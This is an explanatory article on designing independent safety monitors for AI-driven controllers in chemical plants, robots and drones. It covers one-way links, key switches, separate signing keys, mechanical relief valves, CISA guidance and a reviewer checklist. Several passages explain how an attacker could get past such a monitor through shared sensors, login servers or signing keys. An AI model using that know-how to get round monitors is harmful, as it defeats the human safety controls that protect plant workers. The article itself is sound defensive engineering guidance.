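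CISA's December 2025 guidance on AI in industrial equipment recommends sending data out to the AI system without giving it persistent access to the plant. This works well for AI that only gives advice, such as a system that predicts when a pump will wear out. A primary controller cannot work this way because it has to send commands into the plant. The owner can still put a one-way link between the monitor and the rest of the plant.

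A physical key switch protects the monitor's program in a similar way, provided people turn it out of the program position after maintenance, which nobody had done at the Saudi plant. An alarm can warn staff if the key is left in that position. On some controllers, the switch only signals its position to built-in software, which then accepts or rejects changes, so an attacker who has altered that software can bypass the switch.

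The monitor also needs its own accounts, passwords and engineering workstation. It helps if different people hold the passwords for the controller and the monitor, because an attacker who tricks one employee then gets access to only one of the two systems.

Signing protects updates against tampering on the way from the supplier. The supplier signs each update with a secret key, and the monitor installs the update only if the signature is valid. Signing does not help if an attacker can sign false updates, so the controller and the monitor should not rely on the same signing key. The monitor should also reject older versions of its software, since these can have known weaknesses and still carry valid signatures.

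### Separate sensors and mechanical limits

A separate sensor lets the monitor detect danger even when the controller's sensor gives false readings. But many industrial sensors are small computers that technicians can adjust remotely. If an intruder can use the controller's workstation to change the settings of the monitor's sensor, that sensor could report 8 bar when the pressure is 14. A simple sensor wired directly to the monitor avoids this because a technician has to visit it to adjust it.

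Some protective devices use no computer. A pressure switch can cut the current that holds a shutoff valve open, and a steel stop can keep a robot arm from swinging into a walkway. On the chemical vessel, a relief valve could have a spring that presses a disc of 10 square centimetres against an opening with a force of 1,200 newtons. When the pressure reaches 12 bar, the gas pushes the disc back with the same force and the valve starts to open, whatever commands the controller or an intruder sends.

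The relief valve can still fail for physical reasons. Corrosion can jam it, or a worker can leave a hand-operated valve closed in the pipe below it. The relief valve must also release gas at least as fast as the controller can feed it in. If the feed pipe can deliver 2 kilograms a second and the relief valve can release only 1.5, the pressure will keep rising. An owner who installs a larger pump along with a new learned controller may therefore also need a larger relief valve. If the gas is poisonous, the owner needs somewhere safe to send it.

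Mechanical limits work best for hazards that depend on one physical quantity, such as pressure, speed or position. They can't detect a worker behind a pallet or land an aircraft, so vehicles and mobile robots still need computers for most of their protection.

### Government guidance

The December 2025 guidance, which is voluntary, also tells owners to make sure any process using AI can go back to conventional automation or manual control. They should decide in advance when to switch, for example when the AI system's outputs fall below a set safety threshold. The guidance states that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in industrial plants.

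Manual control becomes a weaker fallback if people rarely use it. CISA warns that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the skills to run equipment without it, so the owner has to pay for practice as well as equipment. Conventional automation used as a fallback also needs regular tests, and it is little help in an attack if it runs on the same computer as the AI system.

In April 2026, five US government departments and agencies published CISA's *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026). Under zero trust, the owner keeps checking access according to identity, context and risk, as WaterISAC's *(TLP:CLEAR) CISA Guidance* (2026) explains, so a computer doesn't get access just because it is already on the plant's network. The guide also covers supply chains and "zones and conduits", according to Virtualization Review's *Federal Zero Trust Guide Puts OT Security Under IT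 Scrutiny* (2026). Zones are groups of equipment with similar security needs, and conduits are the controlled connections between them.

Under these principles, an intruder on the Polish wind farms' private mobile network would still have had to prove an identity to each device. But if these checks rely on one login server for both the controller and the monitor, an attacker who takes over that server can change both. A shutdown command should not depend on a login server either, because the server might be unavailable in an emergency. Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA and Partners Publish Zero Trust Guidance For OT Security* says the guide addresses the difficulty of using zero trust where continuous operation and physical safety come first. One sensible approach is to check identities strictly for changes to the monitor's settings and keep the shutdown path free of such checks.

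### The costs of separation

Extra checks cause more false trips. The controller in the S3A experiment ran 4.3 million times a day, so a timing check that gave a false alarm once in a million runs would trip about four times a day. The researchers turned off interrupts and left a processor core unused to keep the timing regular, but they still saw occasional long delays when other devices used the same connection.

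Separation also makes maintenance slower. If a technician must drive three hours to change a setting, the owner may be tempted to install a remote connection, which brings back the shared dependency. Updates delivered on a USB stick can also carry malware, as they did at Natanz. An owner who chooses a one-way link should budget for these visits from the start.

Weight matters most for aircraft. Adding a 300-gram computer to a 2-kilogram drone increases the power it needs to hover by about 23% with the same rotors, which would cut a 30-minute flight to about 24 minutes. Nesti and colleagues give size, weight and power as reasons for putting both halves of their design on one chip. This is a reasonable compromise for a small drone, but there is little reason to accept a shared chip in a chemical plant.

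A separated monitor also loses access to the controller's memory. The controller could partly make up for this by sending its neural network's uncertainty score over a link that accepts only one number in a fixed format. An attacker could fake the score, so the monitor should use it only to act earlier, never to allow a command it would otherwise block.

### Questions for a reviewer

Suppliers may call a monitor independent without saying what it is independent of. A reviewer can assume that an attacker has full control of the primary controller and then ask:

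- Which sensors does the monitor use, and who can change their readings or settings?
- Can the monitor operate the brakes or shutoff valve without the controller's computer, network or power supply?
- Who can change the monitor's program and limits, from which computer, and with which password?
- Do the controller and the monitor get updates from the same supplier, server or signing key?
- What information does the monitor accept from the controller, and would the machine stay safe if all of it were false?
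- What does the machine do if the monitor crashes or loses power?
- How quickly could the controller create a hazard if it sent the worst possible commands, and can the monitor act within that time?
- Which hazards does the monitor not check for, and does anything else protect against them?
- What has anyone connected to the monitor since the last safety review?
- When did someone last test everything from the sensor to the valve or brakes, with the controller sending dangerous commands?
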